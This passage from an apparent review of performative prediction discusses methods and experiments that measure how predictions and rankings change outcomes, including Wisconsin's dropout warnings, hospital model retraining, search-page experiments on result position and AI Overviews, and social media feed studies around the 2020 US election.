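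A recommender acts on its predictions by choosing where items appear on a page, so the case tests a form of influence that operators have, although a position is not strictly a prediction. Clicks were rare, which made the effect harder to detect. When the researchers discarded most of the records without clicks, the detection rate in samples of 1,000 rose from 5 to 23 per cent. Discarding records would not save an auditor much work, because the site would still have to show the items until enough people clicked.

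### Effects that cancel out

The test compares two averages taken over everyone, so Gower-Winter and Krempl have to assume that a prediction affects all kinds of people in the same way. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers are young, and an unfavourable prediction raises their default rate from 10 to 20 per cent but lowers the rate among older borrowers from 20 to 10 per cent. The overall rate is then 15 per cent after either prediction, and the test cannot detect the effect, however large the sample. Comparing whole distributions can reveal cancelling effects on trip times, but not on a yes-or-no outcome such as default, because its distribution consists of a single rate.

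A positive result is still good evidence of influence, but a negative one may mean that opposite effects cancelled out. An investigator who suspected this could test young and older borrowers separately, which by the formula would take 392 people instead of 196. But the investigator would first have to think of dividing borrowers by age.

The test also can't finish until the outcome is known, which for a loan or a school career can take years. It measures the effect of real predictions only if people treat the random ones as real. A doctor who knows that a risk score was chosen at random will ignore it, and one who doesn't know may give a patient the wrong care. Some lenders have randomised loan offers, but no hospital could withdraw life support at random.

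### Testing whether predictions change who arrives

Predictions can also change the mix of cases an operator receives, as when a bank's approvals encourage similar people to apply. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls this change performative drift and proposes a method, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection (CB-PDD), for detecting it in a continuous stream of cases.

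The operator divides the range of one feature, such as income, into bands. It approves everyone in alternate bands and rejects everyone in the others, whatever its model recommends, then swaps the decisions after every 1,000 cases, for example. On a chart of income against time, the decisions form a checkerboard. If approvals attract similar applicants, a band should grow while the operator is approving its members and stop growing after the swap. The effect of an outside cause, such as a recession, would not be expected to reverse at each swap.

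The method measures the growth by comparing the first hundred and last hundred cases in each block. It calculates how the mix changed separately for cases that the checkerboard had classified correctly and wrongly. It then uses the Mann–Whitney U test, a rank-based significance test, to check whether the two sets of changes differ.

Ordinary drift detectors can detect a change but cannot attribute it to the model. In simulations where predictions attracted more cases of the same kind, ADWIN, a detector that monitors the features, found all but the weakest drift and did better than the checkerboard. DDM, which monitors for rising errors, found nothing; self-fulfilling predictions need not increase errors. Neither detector could have distinguished this drift from drift caused by a recession. The checkerboard usually could, unless outside changes came more often than the swaps or happened to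 move a cluster of cases from one band into the next.

The method requires a lot from an operator, who must deliberately misclassify some cases and keep each pattern in place long enough for people to respond. The test should also come early, because once a model has reached a stable point, there is no drift left to detect. The detection rate was already falling when Gower-Winter and colleagues gave a quarter of the cases to a model that produced its own drift.

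All the evidence for CB-PDD comes from simulated drift. It worked almost perfectly on loan and water-quality records except when the added drift was weakest, but failed on credit card data in which only 0.172 per cent of transactions were fraudulent. When there was no performative drift, it still raised an alarm in up to 20 per cent of runs, although the significance threshold was 1 per cent. It also detects only whether performative drift is present, not how strong it is.

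### Learning from recorded predictions

An operator that will not randomise predictions may still have useful records of them. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, propose training a second model to predict each person's outcome from their features and the prediction they received. An investigator can then enter a different prediction and see how the second model's output changes. The approach covers only outcome performativity, and it assumes that one person's prediction does not affect another person's outcome.

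Even when predictions are recorded, it may be impossible to tell from the records how strongly they affect outcomes. Suppose there is one feature x, the deployed model predicts ŷ = x, and the true outcome is y = x + 0.5ŷ. Everyone in the records then has an outcome of 1.5x. Two formulas fit the records perfectly: y = 1.5x, in which the prediction has no effect, and y = 1.5ŷ, in which the outcome depends only on the prediction. More records would not help, because people with the same x always received the same prediction. In general, if a predictor always gives the same answer for the same features, an investigator cannot determine its effect without further assumptions.

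If the operator adds noise to its predictions, for example to protect privacy, people with the same features receive different predictions, and the investigator can compare these people to measure how the predictions affect them. The comparison supports conclusions only about predictions that such people had some chance of receiving.

A complicated predictor can also reveal the effect. If the deployed model predicts ŷ = x + x², the outcome in the example becomes 1.5x + 0.5x². An investigator who knows that x's direct influence on the outcome is linear can attribute the x² term to the prediction and recover the effect of 0.5. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues argue that modern models are often more complex than the relationships they describe. But if x's direct influence is also curved, the investigator will wrongly attribute that curve to the prediction.

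When predictions take only a few values, such as "high risk" and "low risk", an investigator can also estimate their effect by comparing outcomes just above and just below the threshold between two labels. The label changes abruptly at the threshold, while the influence of the features should change smoothly, so a jump in outcomes there is the effect of the label. To apply the estimate to people far from the threshold, the investigator has to assume that the label affects them as much as it affects people near it.

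Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions on 200,000 records built from US census data, to which they added an artificial effect of predictions. When the records could not identify the effect, the second model attributed the whole outcome to the prediction and then did worse on a new deployment than a model that ignored predictions. When the researchers added noise to the deployed model, made it more complex or rounded its predictions, the second model did about as well as one trained on data from the new deployment. The experiments confirm the mathematics, but they do not show how often real systems meet the conditions.

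These methods require the operator to record predictions as well as features and outcomes. Suppose raising a prediction by one unit changes the outcome by α, and a new model's predictions differ from the old model's by a root mean square of d. Once the new model is in use, a model fitted to the old features and outcomes alone will have α²d² added to its mean squared error, which is 25 if α is 0.5 and d is 10. An auditor would also want to know α because it measures how sensitive outcomes are to predictions, which is one reason legal duties to keep prediction logs matter.

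Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, show how to estimate performative risk using only data from before deployment. However, their formula requires the analyst to supply at least the approximate form and strength of the effect, so it cannot replace a test.

### The Wisconsin dropout warnings

This approach can use the threshold in Wisconsin's school warning system. The state's education department ran the system from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). It estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating on time from more than forty features, then added and subtracted a margin that was nearly always about 0.03. It labelled pupils high-risk if the upper figure was below 0.785, low-risk if the lower figure was above 0.785, and moderate-risk otherwise. A high-risk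 label is meant to be self-negating, by prompting counselling or tutoring that keeps the pupil in school.

Pupils with upper figures of 0.784 and 0.786 are almost identical, but only the first gets the high-risk label. Perdomo and colleagues used this in a regression discontinuity design. They took the pupils within 0.01 of the cutoff, fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side and measured the gap between the lines at the cutoff. Pupils on the two sides had similar attendance and backgrounds, and the scores did not bunch on one side of the cutoff. Both findings support treating the labels near the cutoff as effectively random.

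| Change of label | Pupils compared | Estimated effect on graduation | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

Both intervals include zero, so the high-risk label may have done nothing or even slight harm. It may also have helped a great deal, since five points is roughly the gap between schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles of graduation rates in the state. Doubling the width of the band around the cutoff halved the larger estimate to 2.4 points, and the interval still included zero.

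The study had data on about 215,000 pupils, but few were close enough to a cutoff to contribute to the estimates. Randomly assigning the moderate and high labels to the same 1,888 pupils would have reduced the margin of error from 6.8 points to about 3.4, because the analysis would not have had to estimate a line on each side of the cutoff. The estimate applies only to pupils near the cutoff. Even if the label raised graduation by 4.8 points for all of the roughly 11 per cent of pupils who received it, the statewide rate would rise by only about half a point.

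Perdomo and colleagues also tried predicting from predictions. The department retrained its models every year, so pupils with the same features could get different scores in different years. The researchers treated this variation as a source of randomness, but caution that it may not have been random enough. Adding the scores and labels to a model of graduation left its squared error at 0.052. However, the test could miss a benefit to thousands of pupils, because an effect of 4.8 points on 11 per cent of pupils could change the squared error by at most about 0.0003, and the margin of error was 0.002.

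The scores consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating, but most of the error probably came from the model itself. White pupils with scores of around 0.35 graduated about 80 per cent of the time, a gap far larger than any effect of the label that the study found plausible. Effective warnings would also have raised graduation rates above the scores, so the error alone does not show whether the warnings worked.

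It's also unclear what the labels led schools to do. About two-thirds of districts logged in to see the scores each year, but the department did not tell them how to use the scores, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received. A weak effect could mean that schools ignored the labels or that the help did not work. Trials that randomise whole schools aren't limited to pupils near a cutoff, but their results can be just as hard to interpret. Perdomo and colleagues describe one in which the US Department of Education assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt an early warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in those schools, but suspensions and low grades had not, and the schools had struggled to implement the system.

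### Retraining on treated patients

Records of who received help matter even more when an operator retrains its model. Fybish and Susnjak describe a hospital readmission model that shows why, and the numbers used here are invented. Suppose 40 per cent of patients with a certain condition return to hospital within a month without follow-up care, and the care halves this risk. A model trained on old records correctly predicts a risk of 40 per cent. The hospital offers follow-up care to everyone with a predicted risk of at least 30 per cent, so these patients now get it and only 20 per cent return.

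The hospital then retrains the model on the new records. The old prediction of 40 per cent is twice the recorded rate, and the new model predicts 20 per cent, which matches the data. But 20 per cent is below the cutoff, so the hospital stops offering these patients the care and 40 per cent of them return again. Among 1,000 such patients, the update causes 200 extra readmissions. The next round of retraining restores the prediction of 40 per cent, and the cycle repeats. No prediction is stable, because the readmission rate jumps between 20 and 40 per cent at the cutoff.

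The new model wrongly treats the risk with follow-up care as the risk without it. *Actions Have Consequences* cites work by Liley and colleagues showing that naive updating of this kind can make a model worse. It also cites Adam and colleagues' finding that models produce more false positives over time if people rely on them too heavily and the models then learn from the results.

Retraining can also hide an error permanently. If a mortality model wrongly predicts that a group of patients will die, and doctors withdraw treatment as a result, the patients' deaths enter the next training set and seem to confirm the prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data such a model produces never contradict it.

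Recording who received follow-up care would help the hospital estimate the care's effect only if some similar patients went without it. Under a strict cutoff of 30 per cent, all patients with a predicted risk of 40 per cent receive it. The hospital could compare patients just above and just below the cutoff, as in Wisconsin, but that would measure the effect only for patients near the cutoff. To measure it for patients at 40 per cent, the hospital would have to withhold care from some of them at random. That is hard to justify once doctors believe the care works, so the best time for such a trial is before the model goes into use.

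## Experiments on search pages run from outside the company

Outside researchers cannot make a search engine randomise its rankings, but they can change a results page after it reaches a user's browser and before the user sees it. Such experiments provide some of the few direct measurements of performative power, which is how much an operator could change people's behaviour.

### From list position to a bound on power

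A website that shows people a list could always show it in a different order. Hardt and colleagues used this fact to turn studies of list position into lower bounds on performative power. Suppose a site scores every item for each viewer and displays the two items with the highest scores. Let δ be the largest gap between the top two scores for any viewer, and let the action set contain every scoring rule that changes no score by more than δ. One of those rules swaps the top two items for every viewer at once. The bound follows in three steps:

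1. Performative power P is a maximum over the action set, so it is at least the average change that the swap causes in what viewers consume.
2. Each viewer's total change is at least the change in that viewer's chance of choosing the item that used to be on top.
3. The average size of these individual changes is at least the size of the average change, in which rises and falls can cancel out.

The causal effect of position, β, is the size of the average change, so P ≥ β. For example, if moving a video from first to second place cuts the share of viewers who watch it from 30 to 20 per cent, β is 0.1 and P is at least 0.1.

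Experiments usually swap items for only some viewers, whereas P concerns a change made for everyone. To estimate P from such an experiment, researchers must assume no interference, meaning that each person's clicks depend only on what the site shows that person. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner expect this to hold for search adverts over a short period, because people generally don't see each other's clicks. It would be a poor assumption for a video that people watch because their friends are discussing it.

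Hardt and colleagues applied the bound to a study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015), who used a regression discontinuity design, the method later applied to the Wisconsin warnings. An advert received 0.0048 more clicks per impression in the top slot than in the next one down, or about five more per 1,000 impressions, so P is at least 0.0048. The bound is small in absolute terms because few people click on any advert. Adverts in the lower slot averaged 0.02326 clicks per impression, so the higher slot raised clicks by about 21 per cent.

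### The Google Shopping case

The position of search results was also central to a European competition case. On 27 June 2017 the European Commission found that Google had abused its dominance of general search in 13 national markets (summarised in UK Competition Appeal Tribunal, 2025) and fined it €2.42 billion.

According to the General Court of the European Union, the Commission objected to the combination of two practices. Google displayed its own price-comparison service more prominently than competing services, and it applied algorithms that pushed competitors down the ordinary results. The Commission said that even the best-placed competitor appeared on average only on the fourth page. It also found that the diverted visits made up a large proportion of the competitors' traffic and that the competitors could not effectively replace those visits from other sources.

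Google replied that it had introduced its product results to improve search quality. The court held that good intentions would not disprove abuse, because abuse is an objective concept. *The End of the Google Shopping Saga* (Heimann, 2024) recounts that the court largely confirmed the decision in November 2021 and that the EU's highest court upheld that ruling in September 2024. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million for ranking nine of its own services, including a solitaire game, above comparable offerings from other companies, according to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*.

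### The Powermeter experiment

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how many clicks a search engine can redirect this way, using a Chrome extension called Powermeter. When a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page, picked a version at random, rearranged the page to match and revealed it. This usually took about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay for people to notice. If a participant reloaded the page or repeated the search, the extension showed the same version again.

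Google users could see any of seven versions:

- the unaltered page;
- a page with the first and second ordinary results swapped;
- a page with the first and third swapped;
- a page with the second and third swapped;
- a page without shopping boxes, the panels of product offers that Google places above or beside the results;
- a page without shopping boxes or the adverts at the top;
- a page without those boxes and adverts, and with the first and second results swapped.

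On Bing, which few participants used, the extension tested only swapping the first two results. The extension never added anything to a page, so the researchers measured the effect of adding a box by comparing pages that kept their boxes with pages where it had removed them.

The researchers recruited 85 people personally or by email and collected data from September 2023 to January 2024. The extension recorded 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded clicks from each participant's first four days, when awareness of the study might have changed people's behaviour, and clicks on pages where the extension could not reliably identify the results. That left 45,625 clicks, of which 98.9 per cent were on Google. To protect privacy, the extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the sites that people visited.

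| Change to the Google page | Searches compared | Result affected | Share of its clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap first and second results | All | First | 44% |
| Swap first and third results | All | First | About 63% |
| Swap second and third results | All | Second | 39% |
| Add shopping boxes | Those with boxes | First | 23% |
| Add boxes and adverts | Those with boxes | First | 44% |
| Add boxes, and swap first and second | Those with boxes | First | 53% |
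| Add boxes and adverts, and swap first and second | Those with boxes | First | 66% |

Moving Google's first result down one place cut its click rate from 43 to 24 per cent. The paper's introduction gives this relative loss as 42 per cent and its results section as 44 per cent, the figure implied by the rounded click rates. Moving the result down two places cut its click rate by 27 percentage points. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that the Commission had reported an effect of similar size for a two-place move in the UK.

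Using these losses to bound performative power requires ignoring their sign. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues define the effect as the new click rate minus the old one, which makes it −0.19 for the one-place move. As printed, their theorem would then imply only that performative power is at least −0.19, which is true of any operator. The proof includes an absolute value until its last line, where it is dropped. Restoring it gives a bound of 0.19 from the one-place move and a better bound of 0.27 from the two-place move.

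The 66 per cent loss comes from much less data. Only 3.2 per cent of the recorded events, or roughly 1,450 clicks, involved pages with shopping boxes. An even split among the seven versions would give each about 200. The loss was 25 percentage points, and with groups of that size the margin of error would be about 8 points either way, even if every click came from a different person.

The combined effect is also roughly what position and display would produce if they acted independently. A swap leaves the first result with 56 per cent of its clicks, and so does adding boxes and adverts. Multiplying the two gives 31 per cent, a loss of 69 per cent. The experiment therefore gives no sign that demotion and prominent boxes amplify each other.

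### What clicks reveal about the ranking

In every version that changed the order, whichever result appeared first received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues infer that all the tested orders are close to performatively stable, since each produces clicks that seem to justify it. A search engine that ranked results by raw clicks could therefore start with the wrong order and never correct it.

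Google's order did contain information about relevance. Its original first result attracted more clicks in the top position than the second or third result did when the extension put them there. Position and relevance both affected clicks, and the researchers could separate their effects only because they had randomized the positions.

The position effect was larger for searches with more candidate results. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suspect that the top results of such searches are more similar in relevance, so people lose less by choosing the first one. But they did not randomise the number of candidates, so other differences between the searches could explain the pattern.

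### Limits of the Powermeter results

The participants were people the researchers could reach, not a random sample of search users. Random assignment ensures a fair comparison among these 85 people, but others may respond differently. The participants averaged more than 500 clicks each, and one person's clicks tend to be similar, so the data are less informative than 45,625 clicks from different people would be. The estimated effect was larger on Bing than on Google, but the researchers advise caution because the Bing estimate, based on only about 600 searches, was much less precise.

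The extension sent a record only when someone clicked, so the click rates are shares of clicks, not of all searches, which affects the bound. If half of all searches ended without a click, whatever the order of results, a fall of 19 points per click would be a fall of about 10 points per search. If demoting a good result made some people give up without clicking, that effect would not appear in the records.

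The experiment also measured only immediate responses. Participants saw the ordinary page on some searches and altered pages on others, and nothing in early feedback suggested that they noticed the changes. If Google permanently demoted its best results, people might learn to look further down the page or switch to another search engine. An experiment on Bing, part of the Commission's investigation, ended after a week because the altered results were too poor for users.

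Websites had no reason to adapt either, because only 85 people saw the changes. A shop that Google had demoted for everyone could reduce its long-run loss by buying adverts, redesigning its pages or encouraging customers to visit directly. But if the search engine learned from clicks, the loss of clicks could push the shop further down. The short-run effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the long-run one.

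### How much of a shopping site's traffic could Google redirect?

A comparison site also gets visitors from other places, so the effect on its total traffic is smaller than the effect on its clicks from Google. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues work through a hypothetical example with four inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the site's referrals that come from Google | 80% | Assumed, close to a reported maximum of 82% |
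| Share of those referrals that arrive while the site is in the top two results | 70% | Assumed |
| Loss of clicks at the first position | 66% | Measured on searches with shopping boxes |
| Reduction in that loss at the second position | 20% | Assumed |

To be cautious, they apply the smaller second-position loss, 0.8 × 0.66 or about 53 per cent, to both positions. Multiplying this by the two traffic shares gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30 per cent of the site's traffic.

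Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suggest that an investigator could treat this as a conservative lower bound. The tested changes were mild compared with a demotion to page four. The 20 per cent reduction also looks cautious, because in the experiment the second result lost 39 per cent of its clicks when demoted one place, only about a tenth less than the 44 per cent the first result lost.

The traffic shares are much less certain. If only 35 per cent of the referrals arrived while the site was in the top two, the estimated loss would fall to 15 per cent. The 66 per cent figure also includes the effect of adverts, but the case concerned shopping boxes and demotion. Using the 53 per cent measured for those two gives a loss of about 24 per cent. These would still be large losses for a business, but the calculation illustrates a method and does not measure what happened to any real site.

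The two papers that present this calculation both attribute the 82 per cent figure to the Commission's decision, but the Powermeter paper dates it to 2022 and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner date it to 2012. The Commission adopted the decision in June 2017, so the figure cannot describe 2022. The year 2012 is consistent with the decision, and it means the calculation combines clicks from 2023 and 2024 with a traffic share from more than a decade earlier.

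### Removing AI-generated answers

A search engine can also reduce clicks by answering the question itself. In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews to US users by default. These AI-written summaries usually appear above the ordinary results and link to some of their sources, so they could send websites either more visitors or fewer.

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested this with another Chrome extension. They recruited 1,065 desktop users in the United States and followed each for two weeks in January and February 2026. Their extension gave each person the same treatment throughout, whereas Powermeter assigned each search at random. A control group of 396 people saw Google as usual. The extension removed every AI Overview for another 374 people and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95 per cent of people in both groups noticed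 no change or were unsure.

PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%* describes the June 2026 revision of the study. People made 0.62 clicks per search on unpaid links to outside websites when the extension removed the AI Overview and 0.37 when the overview appeared, so the overviews reduced these clicks by about 40 per cent. They also raised the share of searches with no such click from 54 to 73 per cent. The first version of the paper, from April, gave slightly different figures, including a reduction of 38 per cent.

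Searches that did not trigger an AI Overview serve as a check, because the extension had nothing to remove from them. Clicks on these searches did not differ significantly between the groups. The number of searches per person was also similar, so there was no sign that people made up for the lost clicks by searching more.

AI Overviews appeared on about 41 per cent of searches, so their effect on all traffic is smaller than 40 per cent. Removing them added an average of 0.25 clicks per search where they would have appeared, or about 0.10 clicks per search overall. The control group averaged 0.53 clicks per search and would have averaged about 0.63 without AI Overviews, so the summaries removed roughly a sixth of the clicks websites would otherwise have received. Google could remove the summaries itself, so its performative power over these clicks was at least about 0.10 per search in this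 sample.

The effect came almost entirely from summaries at the top of the page. In the April version, removing those raised clicks on outside websites by 88 per cent, while removing summaries from lower positions had no measurable effect. But Google chose the positions and may put summaries at the top for questions that a short answer can settle. An experiment would have to move the same summary up and down the page to show how much position itself matters.

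Where the summary was at the top, it cut clicks on the first ordinary result by nearly half, from 0.23 to 0.12 per search. The first result lost a similar proportion of its clicks in the Powermeter experiment when it moved down one place. To anyone judging by clicks, Google's ordinary results would have seemed to get much worse when the summaries arrived, even if their quality had not changed.

Google has argued that the clicks people still make after seeing an AI Overview are of higher quality. Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful difference between the groups in how quickly people left the sites they clicked on or how long they stayed. The groups also rated their search experience similarly. Agarwal and Sen later reported that links inside the summaries accounted for only about 8 per cent of clicks in the data, so they did little to replace the lost visits.

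The extension sent a further 295 people to AI Mode, Google's conversational search interface. They averaged 0.36 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.53 in the control group. This comparison is much weaker evidence because many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or found a way round it. Those who stayed may have differed from the control group in how often they click.

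### Evidence from ordinary browsing and from Wikipedia

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), an observational Pew Research Center study, found a similar relative difference in the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an AI Overview and in 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in about 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one.

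Google chooses which searches get a summary, and those searches tend to be longer and more often phrased as questions. People might have clicked less on them even without a summary. Chapekis and colleagues still found a difference in clicking after adjusting for the length and wording of the search and for individual habits, but they make no causal claim.

The experiment suggests that this bias can be small. In the April data, the control group made 0.38 clicks per search with a summary and 0.63 without one, so a simple comparison would have put the reduction at 40 per cent, close to the experimental estimate of 38 per cent. The two estimates are close because people clicked about as often on both kinds of search once the extension had removed the summaries, which could be learned only by removing them.

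Pew's absolute click rates are harder to interpret. Pew did not record the pages people saw in March. It collected new copies on 10 and 11 April, and counted a click only if the next address matched a link on the new copy. If a result had dropped off the page by then, Pew would have counted a click on it as leaving Google for another site. This may be one reason Pew found clicks on only 15 per cent of visits without a summary, whereas people in the experiment clicked through on about half of such searches.

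Browser experiments follow a few hundred people on many websites. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) instead covers the whole search audience of one website, Wikipedia. It compares about 500,000 English articles with their German versions, and makes a similar comparison with French. AI Overviews became standard in the United States in May 2024 but did not reach most German and French readers by default until 2025. If traffic in each language would otherwise have changed by the same proportion, any extra fall in English traffic is the effect of AI Overviews.

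From May to December 2024, search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45 per cent relative to German and 4.82 per cent relative to French. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million visits a month. The main threat to this result is any other change that affected English readers more, such as faster adoption of chatbots. The similar estimates from the two comparison languages make it less likely that an unrelated change in one of them produced the result, but they cannot rule out a change specific to English.

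These percentages are much smaller than the experiment's 40 per cent, partly because they average over many people who saw no summary. Only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole loss came from American readers, their search visits fell by about 12 to 14 per cent, a little below the one-sixth reduction across all searches in the experiment. The comparison is rough because Google extended the summaries to other countries during 2024 and kept changing which searches triggered them.

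Other websites may gain from AI Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which the summaries increased the number of comments and commenters on Reddit. They suggest that Reddit benefits because the summaries often link to it, although it does not usually rank near the top of ordinary results. Wikipedia already ranked highly, so it had more clicks to lose.

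## Experiments that change social media feeds

A social media feed, the stream of posts that an app selects for each user, might change what people believe and how they feel about one another. Such changes could take months to appear, whereas moving a search result changes clicks within seconds. Researchers have therefore randomly assigned tens of thousands of people to different feeds and surveyed them afterwards. These experiments greatly changed what people saw but changed their attitudes much less, and in several cases not measurably.

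Most of these experiments measured affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political party than towards the other one. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm).

### The 2020 election studies

Meta let academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. From 24 September to 23 December, Guess and colleagues (2023) compared Meta's usual algorithm, which ranks posts for each user, with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton University's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

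Iyer (2023) summarises the results in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half. The share from sources with the user's own political leaning fell from 53.7 to 48.1 per cent, and the share from the opposing side from 20.7 to 18.7 per cent. People with the chronological feed also spent much less time on both platforms. But the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarisation, issue polarisation, news knowledge or political participation.

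Other experiments in the project had similar results. In an experiment with 23,377 people, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for some users. They found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims. In another experiment, removing reshared posts reduced the political news people saw but did not significantly change polarisation. Allcott and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political adverts for six weeks and detected no effect on polarisation, knowledge or turnout.

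In the most recent paper, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) removed posts by certain sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 users for three months. Meta's fact-checkers had repeatedly caught these sources publishing falsehoods. Exposure to them in the targeted feeds fell by about 70 per cent, but none of ten outcomes changed measurably on either platform. In a UTS commentary, *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu points out that the treatment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. Falsehoods that the fact-checkers had missed stayed in the feed.

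A null result like this limits how large the average effect of removing three posts a day for three months is likely to be. It provides almost no information about what effect Meta could have by changing the other 247 posts.

### Meta's emergency changes

While the experiments were running, Meta changed its ordinary algorithm by introducing 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election, partly to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*). The control group in the chronological-feed experiment therefore saw Facebook's usual feed for only part of the study, and Guess and colleagues did not report the change.

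Guess and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of content was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset of news links to estimate that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent after the election. They concluded that the emergency measures might explain a considerable part of the difference Guess and colleagues attributed to the algorithm.

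A rough calculation shows how much difference this could make. If the measures cut the untrustworthy share of the algorithmic feed by 24 per cent during the last 50 of the experiment's 90 days and did not affect the chronological feed, the algorithmic share averaged about 87 per cent of its usual level over the whole experiment. The usual algorithm would then have shown about 32 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41 per cent less. If the measures had covered all 90 days, the figure would be 22 per cent. On these assumptions, the criticism weakens the finding but doesn't reverse it. The calculation is approximate because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge in election falsehoods may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

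The consequences for polarisation are harder to judge. If Facebook's usual algorithm promotes divisive posts and the emergency version suppressed them, replacing the emergency version with a chronological feed would have reduced exposure to those posts less than replacing the usual algorithm would. The experiment could then have found no effect on polarisation even if the usual algorithm does polarise people. Checking this requires knowing what each measure did and when, and Bagchi and colleagues note that this information is not public for most of the 63 measures.

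Meta replied that it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* report. The company and its research partners said Meta had no control over the paper's conclusions. The editor of *Science*, which had published the paper, said no correction was warranted but ran an editorial to inform readers of the concerns. The paper had acknowledged that its results might have differed under another ranking system.

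Meta's involvement was also disputed. Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* describes an agreement under which Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the text. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to evaluate the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. These safeguards protect what the authors write but do not stop an operator from changing the system under study.

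### Re-ranking hostile posts on X

Browser extensions allow researchers to change feeds without the operator's help, as Powermeter did for search pages. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that used an extension on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2024. A preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the design. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for political violence, and the researchers classed a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up about 11 per cent of what participants saw before the intervention.

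The 1,256 participants used their normal feeds for three days. For the next seven days, the extension moved hostile posts down for some people and added more for others, while control groups for each treatment kept their normal feeds. Moving hostile posts down cut exposure to them by 91 per cent, and adding more raised it by 23 per cent.

Participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. Because the effects went in opposite directions, a chance result is less likely, although both intervals come close to zero. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect from the extension, so few could have been adjusting their answers to suit the researchers.

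The changes in emotion did not appear to last. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower and their sadness about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale. Seeing more hostile posts had roughly the opposite effects. A survey after the experiment found no significant difference in either emotion. It did still find the difference in warmth, but most people would have answered it soon after their last altered feed, so the experiment does not show whether that effect would have lasted another month.

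In a longer test, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or one of five alternative rankings, which the extension applied to Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Some rankings promoted constructive posts, and one added news from credible outlets. On average, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread). The gap between ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees.

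Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on wellbeing, news knowledge, empathy with the other party or support for partisan violence. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The rankings cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook but raised it by 0.32 minutes on X.

The researchers suspect that they measured the effect of the rankings after users had adapted, because industry experience suggests that adapting to a new algorithm takes about three months. Political attitudes may take longer to settle than app use, however. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, compared with 16,823 for the first, although the researchers found no sign that drop-out differed between groups. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw ordinary feeds on their phones.

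### Switching X's algorithm on and off

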